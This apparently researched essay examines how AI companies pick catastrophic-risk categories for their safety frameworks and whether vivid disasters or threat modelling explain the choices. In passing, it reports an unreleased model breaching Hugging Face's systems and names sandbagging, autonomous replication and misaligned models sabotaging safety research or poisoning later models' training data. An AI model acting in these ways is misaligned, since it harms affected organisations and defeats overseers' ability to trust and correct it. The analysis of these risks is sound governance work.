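# How recent disasters shape which catastrophic risks AI labs choose to evaluate

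## Which catastrophic risks AI companies test for

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them for a short list of catastrophic dangers. Nearly every company's list includes biological weapons, most include cyberattacks, and many include the possibility that AI systems will speed up AI research or escape human control. Companies publish these lists in policies usually called safety frameworks, which also set how capable a model must be before a danger counts as serious and what the company will then do about it.

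The dangers on AI companies' lists of catastrophic risks get test budgets, outside specialists and often a rule about when to hold a model back, while even a grave danger left off the lists may get none of these. It therefore matters how the companies chose, and there are competing explanations, which could all be partly true. The companies may have reasoned from the ways a model could plausibly cause mass harm. They may have had recent disasters in mind, above all the COVID-19 pandemic. Or they may have adopted categories that governments already used and kept the ones they knew how to measure. Weighing these explanations requires knowing what the lists contain, and the common shorthand, "bio, cyber and nuclear", is inaccurate.

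### Safety frameworks since 2023

METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of a frontier AI safety policy in 2023. Anthropic's version history for its Responsible Scaling Policy begins on September 19 of that year (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI followed on December 18 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares them.

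The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and some now have legal backing. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that includes thresholds for catastrophic risk. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act asks signatories to define tiers of risk, which must be measurable.

Companies also revise these documents often. Anthropic had issued nine versions by July 2026, five of them since February. The February rewrite changed what a threshold commits the company to. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic declines to promise that it will meet the industry-wide standard alone. It argues that the overall danger depends on every developer, so the world could become less safe if a careful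 company stopped while others carried on.

### How a risk category becomes a test

Before a company can test an AI model for a risk as broad as "biological weapons", it needs a threat model, which describes how an actor could use the AI model's abilities to cause a specific harm. In one of Meta's threat models, roughly, small groups of people with low or moderate skill become able to carry out complex laboratory work, and known weapons of medium impact spread to people who could not have made them before.

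The company uses its threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its framework calls for stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each threshold at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm. OpenAI, whose wording METR reproduces, has two thresholds in each category. In biology and chemistry, a model is "High" if it meaningfully helps a novice with only a basic technical background create a known threat. It is "Critical" if an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if the model, once connected to laboratory equipment, could do the whole job without a person. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for a High model and during development for a Critical one, whether or not anyone plans to release it.

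These thresholds measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model compared with the tools available without it. A closely related measure is marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. A model that recites a page from a library textbook adds very little. Both measures depend on the baseline, and the companies have picked different ones. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI, and Anthropic, for one of its weapons thresholds, uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. The choice matters because a baseline that moved forward every year would make each new model look nearly harmless, since last year's model could already do most of the same things.

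Evaluations test how near a model is to a threshold. In biology, specialists write questions and compare the model's answers with those of experts, or run uplift trials to see how much the model helps novices. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for two models released on November 17, has one group of evaluations for High biological ability, another for Critical, and some exploratory ones. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test for which OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model had to estimate the probability that each experiment supported a given hypothesis. In another test, Sequitur Research had the model alter, in simulation, the DNA of three harmless organisms that stood in for dangerous ones. Neither test directly measures the ability to make a weapon. Testers use stand-ins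 because nobody can responsibly run the real experiment, and they have to judge how well a stand-in predicts the real danger.

Test results can change a model before release. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had access to the larger of the two models, GPT-6.2 Astra, from October 26. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants, including one in which OpenAI had switched off the separate filters that normally surround the model. That variant rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every such request. The variants with full production safeguards had already refused these requests, so the gap was in a second layer of protection.

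The safeguards required also depend on the category of risk. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, a High rating in biology and chemistry requires security against theft of the model and protections against misuse. A High rating in cyber requires both, and probably also protections against the model itself when OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. A High rating in self-improvement requires only security against theft. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra is rated High in self-improvement, High in biology and chemistry, and Critical in cyber.

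Anthropic no longer specifies in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, because it says the field is moving too fast. Instead, it asks developers for a strong argument that the harm in question will not become significantly more likely. This leaves room for judgement, and Anthropic concedes that people may disagree about what a good argument is.

### The lists of seven companies

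Several frameworks use the abbreviation CBRN, which groups four rather different technologies (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) into one class. The table's rows for Anthropic and OpenAI are based on the companies' own documents. The rows for the other five companies give the categories that METR recorded in December 2025, and some may be out of date because companies often revise their frameworks.

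| Company | Version | Weapons | Cyberattacks | AI research and loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological | No specific threshold | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated research | None |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical | Yes | AI self-improvement | None |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0, as of December 2025 | CBRN | Yes | Machine-learning research; misalignment | Yes |
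| Meta | As of December 2025 | Chemical and biological | Yes | None | None |
| Microsoft | As of December 2025 | CBRN | Yes | Advanced autonomy, including AI research | None |
| Amazon | As of December 2025 | CBRN | Yes | Automated AI research | None |
| xAI | As of December 2025 | CBRN, under malicious use | Yes, under malicious use | Loss of control | None |

The shorthand overstates the place of nuclear weapons, which no company in the table treats as a separate category. Four companies include them under CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), while Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta name only chemical and biological weapons. METR found that the most common threat models across all twelve published policies were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI development. "Bio, cyber and AI research" would be a fairer summary, though Meta's policy doesn't cover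 AI research and Anthropic's has no threshold for cyber.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, covered CBRN weapons as a group and also cyber operations. Version 3.4 has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One of these applies when a model could significantly help a person or group with basic technical training to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. The other applies when a well-funded team could use a model in place of the few hundred or so specialists able to develop new weapons of this kind. Another threshold concerns misaligned AI systems, whose aims differ from those their developers intended. It applies where people rely heavily on such systems and give them access to sensitive assets, so that sabotage by the systems could raise the odds of a later catastrophe. The last threshold concerns models that could automate or dramatically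 speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI.

None of these is specific to cyberattacks or nuclear weapons, although weapons development could indirectly include either. Anthropic keeps this policy for the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most and deals with other concerns elsewhere, such as in its rules for users, so a missing threshold doesn't mean that it ignores the subject.

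OpenAI has two lists of risks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biology and chemistry, cyber, and AI self-improvement. With that version, the company stopped specifically evaluating a fourth area, persuasion, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported. In May 2026 OpenAI added a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet Californian and European rules. Its categories are cyber offence, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks, harmful manipulation (the use of a model to change beliefs or behaviour deceptively and at large scale) and loss of control (harm from AI systems that act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, in ways those people cannot correct). OpenAI included nuclear weapons and manipulation in this list for regulators but not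 in the list it drew up for itself. The table uses the Preparedness Framework because OpenAI (2026) describes it as still the foundation of its approach.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting that framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Six weeks later, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still "working on a framework" to codify its new training practices. The GPT-6.2 system card of November 17 still assesses the models on the same three categories as before. As of early December 2026, version 2 of the framework appears to be the latest published edition.

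### Salience, availability and three decisions

Suppose a house burns down. The neighbours talk about little else, and they feel that their own homes are more likely to burn than they thought before. The fire is salient, meaning that it draws strong attention whether such fires are common or rare. The neighbours raise their estimate because of the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The actual risk to their homes has not changed, unless those homes share the cause of the fire.

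Some of the neighbours will also check their smoke alarms, and a few will find flat batteries. For those few, the fire leads them to correct years of neglect. Similarly, an AI company that reacts to a disaster may have given the danger too little attention before, so its reaction alone doesn't show bias. A critic would also need some independent idea of how much attention the danger deserves.

A disaster could influence at least three decisions in a framework, so it helps to know which one is meant. The most obvious is which categories to include. OpenAI has published criteria for choosing them, and it also keeps a separate list of "research categories" for dangers it does not yet understand or cannot yet measure well. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists examples such as autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps itself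 running, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests. The 2023 version of the framework already had a workstream for finding new categories, under the heading "unknown unknowns".

A company must also decide how severe a harm has to be before it counts. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is more concrete and covers weapons that could have consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. This threshold uses the pandemic as a measure of severity, which a company could do even for a category it would have listed anyway.

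Companies also decide how much to test each category. According to Turner, biology takes up pages 7 to 22 of the GPT-6.2 system card. Page counts are a crude measure of effort, but a category can clearly stay on a company's list for years with either little testing or a lot. Anthropic's threshold for automated research extends to energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now the company deliberately evaluates only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess and partly because progress there could quickly bring on the other threats.

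Dates can sometimes show which of these decisions an event could have affected. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had listed cyber as a tracked category by April 2025, so the breach cannot explain why cyber is on the list, though it could well explain some of the effort that followed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out tighter isolation of research systems and wider monitoring of models in training. The company attributes the urgency to the breach and to preliminary evidence that Astra, then still in development, might meet the Critical threshold for cyber. Axios noted that OpenAI also told reporters the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach.

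## The view that threat modelling chose the categories

The companies say they chose the categories by reasoning about possible threats. A general-purpose model could assist with a wide range of harms, from forging invoices to making nerve gas, and no company can test for all of them. So specialists asked which harms would be severe enough, and close enough to what a model can do, to justify holding a model back. On this account, biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research met both criteria, and would have done so regardless of what had been in the news.

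### Four features of a risk that needs a framework

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives the most developed version of this explanation. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum argues that safety frameworks are especially valuable for risks with four features.

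The model must add risk beyond what existing tools such as search engines already pose. The harm must be severe and large in scale. It must also be credible, meaning that someone can describe a believable path to it, even if an unlikely one. The remaining feature, which the Forum calls velocity and irreversibility, is that the harm could arrive all at once or be impossible to undo.

Together these four features make a good argument for testing before release, because they describe cases in which a test could prevent harm that no later correction could. If a model makes fake restaurant reviews easier to write, the damage builds up slowly, people notice, and the company can change the model or ban the users. A company that released a model able to guide an amateur through making a weapon might have no chance to correct the mistake. Holding back that model would protect nobody, though, if a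 search engine already offered the same guidance. The four features also exclude harms that build up slowly, however large those become.

Companies still have to decide where to set the thresholds. The Forum gives tens of billions of dollars as an example of large economic damage. That is close to the threshold in the British government's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it costs tens of billions of pounds or kills more than 1,000 people. OpenAI defines severe harm as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or thousands of people dead or gravely injured. A cyberattack that cost $50 billion and hurt nobody would count by the Forum's figure but not by OpenAI's.

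### Working back from a catastrophe or forward from an ability

Companies borrowed threat modelling from cybersecurity and national security. The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways to start it. An analyst can begin with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and work back through the steps an attacker would have to take, asking at each step whether a model could supply what the attacker lacks. Or the analyst can begin with something models can do, such as finding flaws in software, and work forward to the harm that might follow.

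The Forum thinks effective threat modelling usually combines working back from catastrophes with working forward from a model's abilities. A team that works back from catastrophes finds routes only to disasters somebody has already imagined, and recent events could easily influence what people imagine. Working forward from abilities may turn up harms nobody had pictured, but a general-purpose model has so many abilities that the search has no obvious end.

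Meta first names the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, then maps how each could come about, and then asks what capabilities a model would need. Its laboratory threat model, for example, starts with the spread of known weapons and works back to help with laboratory work. This method ties testing to real harm, since a high score on a chemistry exam matters only if it makes one of those outcomes more likely. But a danger missing from the initial list of outcomes never gets a scenario, a threshold or a test.

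Once a danger seems worth investigating, researchers forecast when models will gain the relevant abilities, survey experts, hold workshops with specialists in fields such as biosecurity, and run tabletop exercises. They also study the history of comparable technologies. This work should produce a scenario that specifies the attacker's tasks, the model abilities the attacker would exploit, and any other tools involved.

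The Forum acknowledges that all this rests on little evidence. Nuclear engineers can often estimate the chance of an accident from records of how often components have failed. But most estimates for advanced AI are qualitative, and the numerical ones often come from experts. Experts are prone to the availability heuristic too, so a structured process probably weakens the influence of vivid events without removing it.

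One category does seem to come from reasoning about the future. The Forum points out that weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks have historical precedents, whereas the dangers of highly autonomous AI, including AI that automates its own development, are entirely novel. No company could therefore have added automated AI research to its list in response to a past disaster. OpenAI makes the general point in a footnote to its framework, writing that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but that new kinds of severe harm may call for significant safeguards even if they have never occurred. The statement alone would be weak evidence, but OpenAI also tracks self-improvement, so it has acted on the principle at least once.

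### OpenAI's five criteria, applied to chemical weapons

OpenAI has turned this kind of reasoning into a checklist. A capability becomes a Tracked Category if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Chemical weapons, which share a category with biological ones, are a useful case because they don't obviously pass or fail.

A risk is plausible if someone can identify a chain of causes leading from the model to severe harm. The chain for chemical weapons is simple to describe. A person with basic technical training wants to make a known weapon but cannot. A model provides the help they need, and they make the weapon and use it.

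For a risk to be measurable, OpenAI must be able to build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm. Chemical weapons meet this requirement less well than biological weapons, because OpenAI assesses them partly through biological tests. It gives priority to those tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for the whole category. Using biological results to assess chemical risk is reasonable only if models that are good at the biology also tend to be good at the chemistry.

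The severity criterion requires a plausible threat model that ends in thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A large chemical release in a crowded place might reach the lower end of that range. Going far beyond that would be harder, because chemical agents don't spread from person to person as infections can. OpenAI's example of how millions might die is a novel biological agent with high mortality and easy transmission.

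OpenAI counts an outcome as "net new" if no one could bring it about "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" without advanced AI, using tools like those available in 2021. Governments have long made chemical weapons in quantity, but a chemical attack by a novice who could not have managed one in 2021 would still be net new. This is a sensible way to think about uplift, but almost any familiar crime becomes net new if the analyst specifies a sufficiently unskilled criminal, so the criterion excludes little on its own.

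The last criterion is the easiest to meet. Harm must either be felt immediately or be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists, and a poisonous gas can injure people as soon as it reaches them. An epidemic would take longer to cause harm, so it would qualify only if there were no feasible remedy.

Chemical weapons meet the five criteria, but only if OpenAI uses biological tests in place of chemical ones and describes the attacker as a novice. A company that wanted to leave them out could have done so by applying the same criteria more strictly.

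OpenAI was already tracking biology and cyber when it introduced the criteria in April 2025, with version 2 of its framework. The published criteria therefore cannot have led it to choose those two categories, although similar reasoning inside the company may have. OpenAI also credits Meta's framework as a partial source for the criteria. The agreement between companies is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because companies that read one another's documents do not reach their conclusions independently.

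However, the criteria also changed the old list. In the same revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research categories, removed persuasion from the framework and split a broad category called "model autonomy" into parts, of which it now tracks only self-improvement. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, describes the tracked categories as established areas with mature evaluations, so ease of measurement probably influenced the outcome as well.

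### Twelve frameworks and a benchmark from older industries

Threat modelling supports the companies' explanation only if they used it to choose the categories as well as to analyse the risks within each one. A company can model the threat from biological weapons in great detail without asking whether they should take priority over another risk. The published frameworks contain a good deal about the analysis within each category and much less about how the companies chose between categories.

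The most detailed check on this is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI. It grades twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria carry different weights and cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Each of the 780 scores is a percentage, given with the text that supports it and an explanation. Companies could earn partial credit. Anthropic, for example, scored 75% on having a senior executive in charge of risk because it documented a similar position in detail, while three companies scored 25% because they mentioned an adjacent role without describing it.

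Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The median score for identifying risks, the most relevant heading here, was 16%. This heading covers how a company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones and models how a risk turns into harm. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 47% for identifying risks, about three times the median, so the low median is not simply the result of an impossible standard.

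Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks tend to concentrate on categories fixed in advance, such as weapons and cyberattacks, without a process for detecting emerging threats. This is compatible with the Forum's own report that "some developers" research unknown or emerging risks, for instance by investigating how people use released models or by consulting experts in fields outside the current categories. If threat modelling had selected the categories from a wide range of risks, one would expect companies to describe how they survey that range and to promise to repeat the survey as models improve, but few do.

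The companies can fairly reply that a published policy may understate the work behind it. A detailed account of the easiest route to a biological weapon would be dangerous to publish. Companies also have a legal reason to promise little. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, so a lawyer might well advise leaving out any procedure the company could fail to follow. The documents also contain signs of internal work. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat model for each tracked category.

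Stelling and colleagues accept much of this. They acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice, that they assessed whether commitments were present and not how good they were, and that scoring involves subjective judgement. They add that low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation. Their benchmark also comes from an earlier framework by Siméon Campos and colleagues, and Campos co-wrote their study too, so the companies' scores partly measure agreement with one group's idea of good practice.

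Even so, the scores show that an outsider reading the frameworks in 2025 had little means of checking whether the companies had used threat modelling to choose the categories, though they may have done so. The missing search for unknown risks is harder to excuse than the missing detail, because a company could promise to repeat such a search every year, and describe who would take part, without helping an attacker.

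### The criteria in Anthropic's Risk Reports

Since that study, Anthropic has published part of the missing reasoning. Its policy now calls for a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report must state the criteria the company used to choose which catastrophic risks to assess. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February and gives the criteria in an appendix.

Anthropic begins with a combination of high potential damage and high likelihood. The underlying idea is expected damage, which is the probability of each harm (p) multiplied by its size (d), summed over all the harms in question:

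expected damage = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + p₃d₃ + …

An unlikely catastrophe can outrank a common nuisance on this measure. Anthropic's researchers have described AI-assisted biological attacks as a low-probability, high-impact danger, while granting that a sceptic might reasonably prioritise other threats.

The same arithmetic explains how sabotage by AI systems got onto the list, though sabotage may not directly injure anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a global catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening, and that a misaligned model tampering with safety research would raise the chance to 3%. The tampering then adds half as much expected harm as the original danger. Anthropic also uses a 50% increase in its own example, and concludes that the potential impact of sabotage is nearly as large as that of the catastrophes it makes more likely. This argument relies on a model of how harm happens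 and does not draw on any past disaster.

AI must also clearly add to the risk that other technologies and background conditions already create, which is close to the Forum's test of marginal risk. Anthropic then gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. Finally, it considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether early warning signs would be hard to get, in which case prevention matters more.

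The check against history is particularly relevant to the influence of recent disasters. A rule that asks how often such attacks have actually happened, and how much damage they did, pushes against the availability heuristic. If Anthropic applies the rule seriously, it should be less likely to chase headlines. The exception is a wide one, however. "Specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern" may be exactly what a company already worried about a threat will find. (Anthropic also introduces its subjects as "particularly salient catastrophic risks", though there the word probably means no more than "important".)

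The appendix gives no estimates for the dangers that Anthropic considered but did not prioritise, and Anthropic admits that it only sometimes makes rough calculations of expected damage and otherwise relies on informal reasoning. It defends the short list mainly on practical grounds. It expects that concentrating on a few threats will produce robust safeguards, some of which will help against other dangers too, and that a much longer list would leave too few staff to work on each threat. This is a good reason to keep the list short, but explaining why these threats are on it and others aren't would require a comparison between them, which Anthropic doesn't provide.

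Publication has at least allowed outsiders to challenge the company's threat models. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and concluded that its overall argument missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research well before fully automating it, which could also contribute to the danger. METR also found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still depend largely on the company's own reporting.

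Anthropic published another Risk Report in August 2026, covering misaligned AI, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found it odd that the company still left cyberattacks out of its core threat models. He understood the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thought a company has to deal with them in practice.

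In its August report, Anthropic describes eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of later models or undermining decisions inside a major government. Its case that the overall risk is low relies partly on the claim that this threat modelling is sufficient. thezvi's deeper objection is to that claim, because Anthropic chose the eight pathways and then prepared for them. Its success against those eight is therefore little evidence of how it would handle a ninth. Machine-learning researchers solve a similar problem by testing a model on examples that they kept out of its training. A list of threats could provide a similar test only if the people who built the defences had not seen it.

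He also points to a gap in Anthropic's threat model. In February, Anthropic counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of sabotage. He says the August version excludes honest mistakes and concentrates on intentional harm. Yet he argues that in the OpenAI failures that led up to the Hugging Face breach, most of the harm was incidental to what the models were trying to do. If he is right, events that summer gave Anthropic a reason to keep honest mistakes in its threat model.

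### What would follow if this view were right

If labs chose the categories by threat modelling, their lists should include any danger that meets their criteria, even if nothing like it has ever happened, and exclude the rest, even if the public is worried about them. OpenAI's 2025 revision fits this fairly well, since it kept self-improvement, which had no precedent, and dropped persuasion, which had attracted plenty of attention.

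The lists should also change when evidence about models changes. Anthropic has revised its thresholds several times for roughly this reason. In March 2025 it split its threshold for automated AI research into two levels, and in May 2026 it rewrote the one for novel chemical and biological weapons to match the threat it had in mind more closely. But these revisions adjusted existing categories, and cyber is a harder test. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber abilities of any models it had released, yet its policy still has no threshold specific to cyberattacks. That may be consistent with its criteria, because it sets a high bar for a catastrophe. But OpenAI uses rather similar criteria and has cyber as one of only three tracked categories, so the criteria evidently allow more than one list.

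Evidence can change a category only if the tests can still detect it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted the August report on an unreleased model that Anthropic called Model 2. The company was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer detected increases in its models' capabilities. Companies may also revise a threshold for convenience. thezvi expects that if a model technically crossed a line but seemed harmless, Anthropic or a competitor would move the line or find another way around it. An outsider would struggle to tell such a change from an honest correction, so the stated reasons and dates are worth checking.

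The timing of a change is harder to interpret when it follows an AI incident. A model breaking into a company's systems is a vivid event, but it is also evidence about what models can do. Anthropic attributed some of its increased uncertainty in August to incidents involving its models' behaviour in cyber evaluations, and a careful threat modeller would have responded the same way. A change that follows such an incident is therefore not evidence for or against this view unless we know what the company learned from the incident. COVID-19 is a clearer case because people learned from it how much damage a disease can do and how badly governments can cope, but nothing about the abilities of language models.

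## The view that vivid events chose the categories

On this view, the people who wrote the first safety frameworks picked the dangers that came most easily to mind. They were writing in 2023, soon after a pandemic, which very likely affected what they pictured when they thought of a catastrophe. They could have been careful and sincerely believed they were reasoning about threats, while recent events determined which threats they thought of first.

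The case for this view rests on about fifty years of research in psychology and political science. It is strong for ordinary people making quick judgements, fairly strong for legislatures, and much weaker for a team of specialists inside a company.

### Letters, names and causes of death

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman named the availability heuristic. Their paper *Availability* (1973) reported ten studies with about 1,500 participants. In one, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but it is much easier to think of words that start with K, like "kitchen", than words with K in third place, like "ask". For most of the letters, 105 people chose the first position. In another version, offering money for accuracy made no difference.

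The experiment closest to the argument about disasters used recorded lists of 39 names, each with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Listeners later recalled about 12 of the famous names and 8 of the others. A separate group of 99 people judged whether the list held more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

Tversky and Kahneman thought people often get a decent answer when they judge how common an event is by how easily examples come to mind, because common events are usually easier to recall than rare ones. The method fails when something other than frequency, such as fame or drama, makes the examples easy to recall.

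They also speculated about events so unusual that nobody can count past cases. They suggested that people judge the likelihood of such an event by how easily they can come up with a plausible story leading to it from the present, and that a compelling story may then keep them from thinking of others. They did not test this idea, but it is the part of their work that most resembles threat modelling. The Frontier Model Forum wants a believable path to harm before a risk counts as credible. An analyst will find such a path much faster when a recent disaster has already supplied most of the story, so this requirement may guard against bias less well than it seems to.

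Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) applied the idea to real dangers in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. In one experiment, they told 40 people that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the yearly deaths from 40 other causes. The typical estimates below are geometric means, a kind of average that limits the effect of a few extreme guesses.

| Cause of death | Deaths per year in official statistics | Typical estimate |
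|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |

People generally overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, so the low figure for stroke doesn't by itself show that vividness matters. Tornadoes and lightning are a better comparison, because lightning killed slightly more people, yet the typical estimate for tornadoes was more than five times higher. The estimates for homicide and stroke were almost equal, although stroke killed eleven times as many people.

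Lichtenstein and colleagues also went through 184 days of a local newspaper from 1975. It had reported 278 deaths by homicide and 29 by suicide, although suicide was the more common cause, and no deaths from diabetes. After accounting for people's general tendency to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones, how often the paper reported a cause predicted their errors in this experiment better than anything else the researchers measured.

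They then tried to remove the bias by showing 29 new participants the earlier wrong answers and explaining how publicity and memorable cases had probably caused the errors. On average, about 54% of these participants improved on the earlier answer to a question, compared with 52% of those who had received no explanation. So an AI company can't assume that reading about the availability heuristic protects its staff from it.

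The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, the best known of this research's persistent critics, thinks rules of thumb mostly suit the world people live in. He also objects that "availability" is too loose a label to test, since it can mean how many examples a person recalls or how easily they come. The letter experiment also has a weakness in its design. Only eight consonants are more common in third place than in first, and Tversky and Kahneman tested five of them. Someone who had noticed that most consonants turn up more often at the start of a word would have got all five wrong without trying to recall any examples.

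Later research has found only limited evidence that people's errors in judging causes of death mirror distortions in media coverage. People also seem to give some weight to where a remembered example came from. If they trust cases from their own lives more than cases from the news, COVID-19 would have had an unusually strong influence, because it affected nearly everyone directly.

### Flood insurance after a flood

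People's purchases are better evidence of their beliefs than their answers to a psychologist. American homeowners decide each year whether to buy flood insurance, and the federal government sets the price without considering whether a particular home has flooded. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) compared purchases in thousands of communities before and after large floods between 1990 and 2007.

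The number of flood insurance policies per person rose by 8% in the year of a flood and peaked the year after, at 9% above its level before the flood. It then fell steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. The effect was about the same for more and less costly floods.

Flood insurance purchases also rose in communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had, by about a third as much as in the flooded communities. The increase was the same whether or not the two communities had similar flood histories, so these homeowners apparently reacted to news of the flood without considering how relevant it was to their own risk.

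The availability heuristic would explain all this, but so would ordinary learning by people with short memories. Gallagher found that the data fit a Bayesian model, in which people update their estimate of the risk after each flood, provided that they forget older floods or never knew about them. Newcomers may explain some of the decline in insurance purchases, which was faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones, although counties with high and low migration showed no clear difference. At a company that hires quickly, awareness of a danger could fade in the same way, even if no one there is biased.

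The rise in insurance purchases after a flood may also have been an improvement. Economists generally think too few Americans insure against floods, and if they are right, the mistake was letting the policies lapse. If the same is true of AI companies, a sudden interest in a danger would be less worrying than a gradual loss of interest after news coverage fades.

### Dread and the neglect of probability

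Some dangers worry people whether or not they have happened recently. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, examined what shapes people's perception of risks from technology. Slovic's best-known answer is dread, a combination of qualities that tended to go together when people rated hazards in surveys. Hazards that seemed hard to control also seemed potentially catastrophic, likely to kill and frightening at a gut level. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people judged it and the more they wanted governments to regulate it. This was true even of hazards that killed few people in an average year, and nuclear power is the standard example.

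Dread can also make people ignore how likely something is. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, report an experiment in which the experimenters vividly described the cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. People offered about as much money to remove the risk when it was ten times smaller. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, adds that the same inattention can lead people to treat a far from trivial risk as if it didn't exist.

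An engineered disease that kills millions has every quality that Slovic associated with dread. Biological weapons might therefore have come first on the companies' lists even without a pandemic, and dread might also explain why chemical weapons are on them. But it doesn't explain why none of the seven companies compared earlier gives nuclear weapons, which are surely dreaded as much, a category of their own. The two explanations also predict different patterns over time, because the effect of a recent event might fade after nine years, while there is no particular reason to expect dread to fade.

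### From a frightened neighbourhood to a federal law

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes one way that individuals' bias toward easily recalled events can spread into policy. The process usually starts with a striking event, which a few people publicly say reveals a serious danger. Others, who know little about the danger themselves, treat these claims as evidence, which is reasonable for each of them individually. People with private doubts keep quiet or go along because they don't want to seem callous. The public then hears a lot about the danger and little doubt, so examples come to mind more easily and more people become convinced. Activists, officials or companies who understand this process can deliberately encourage it.

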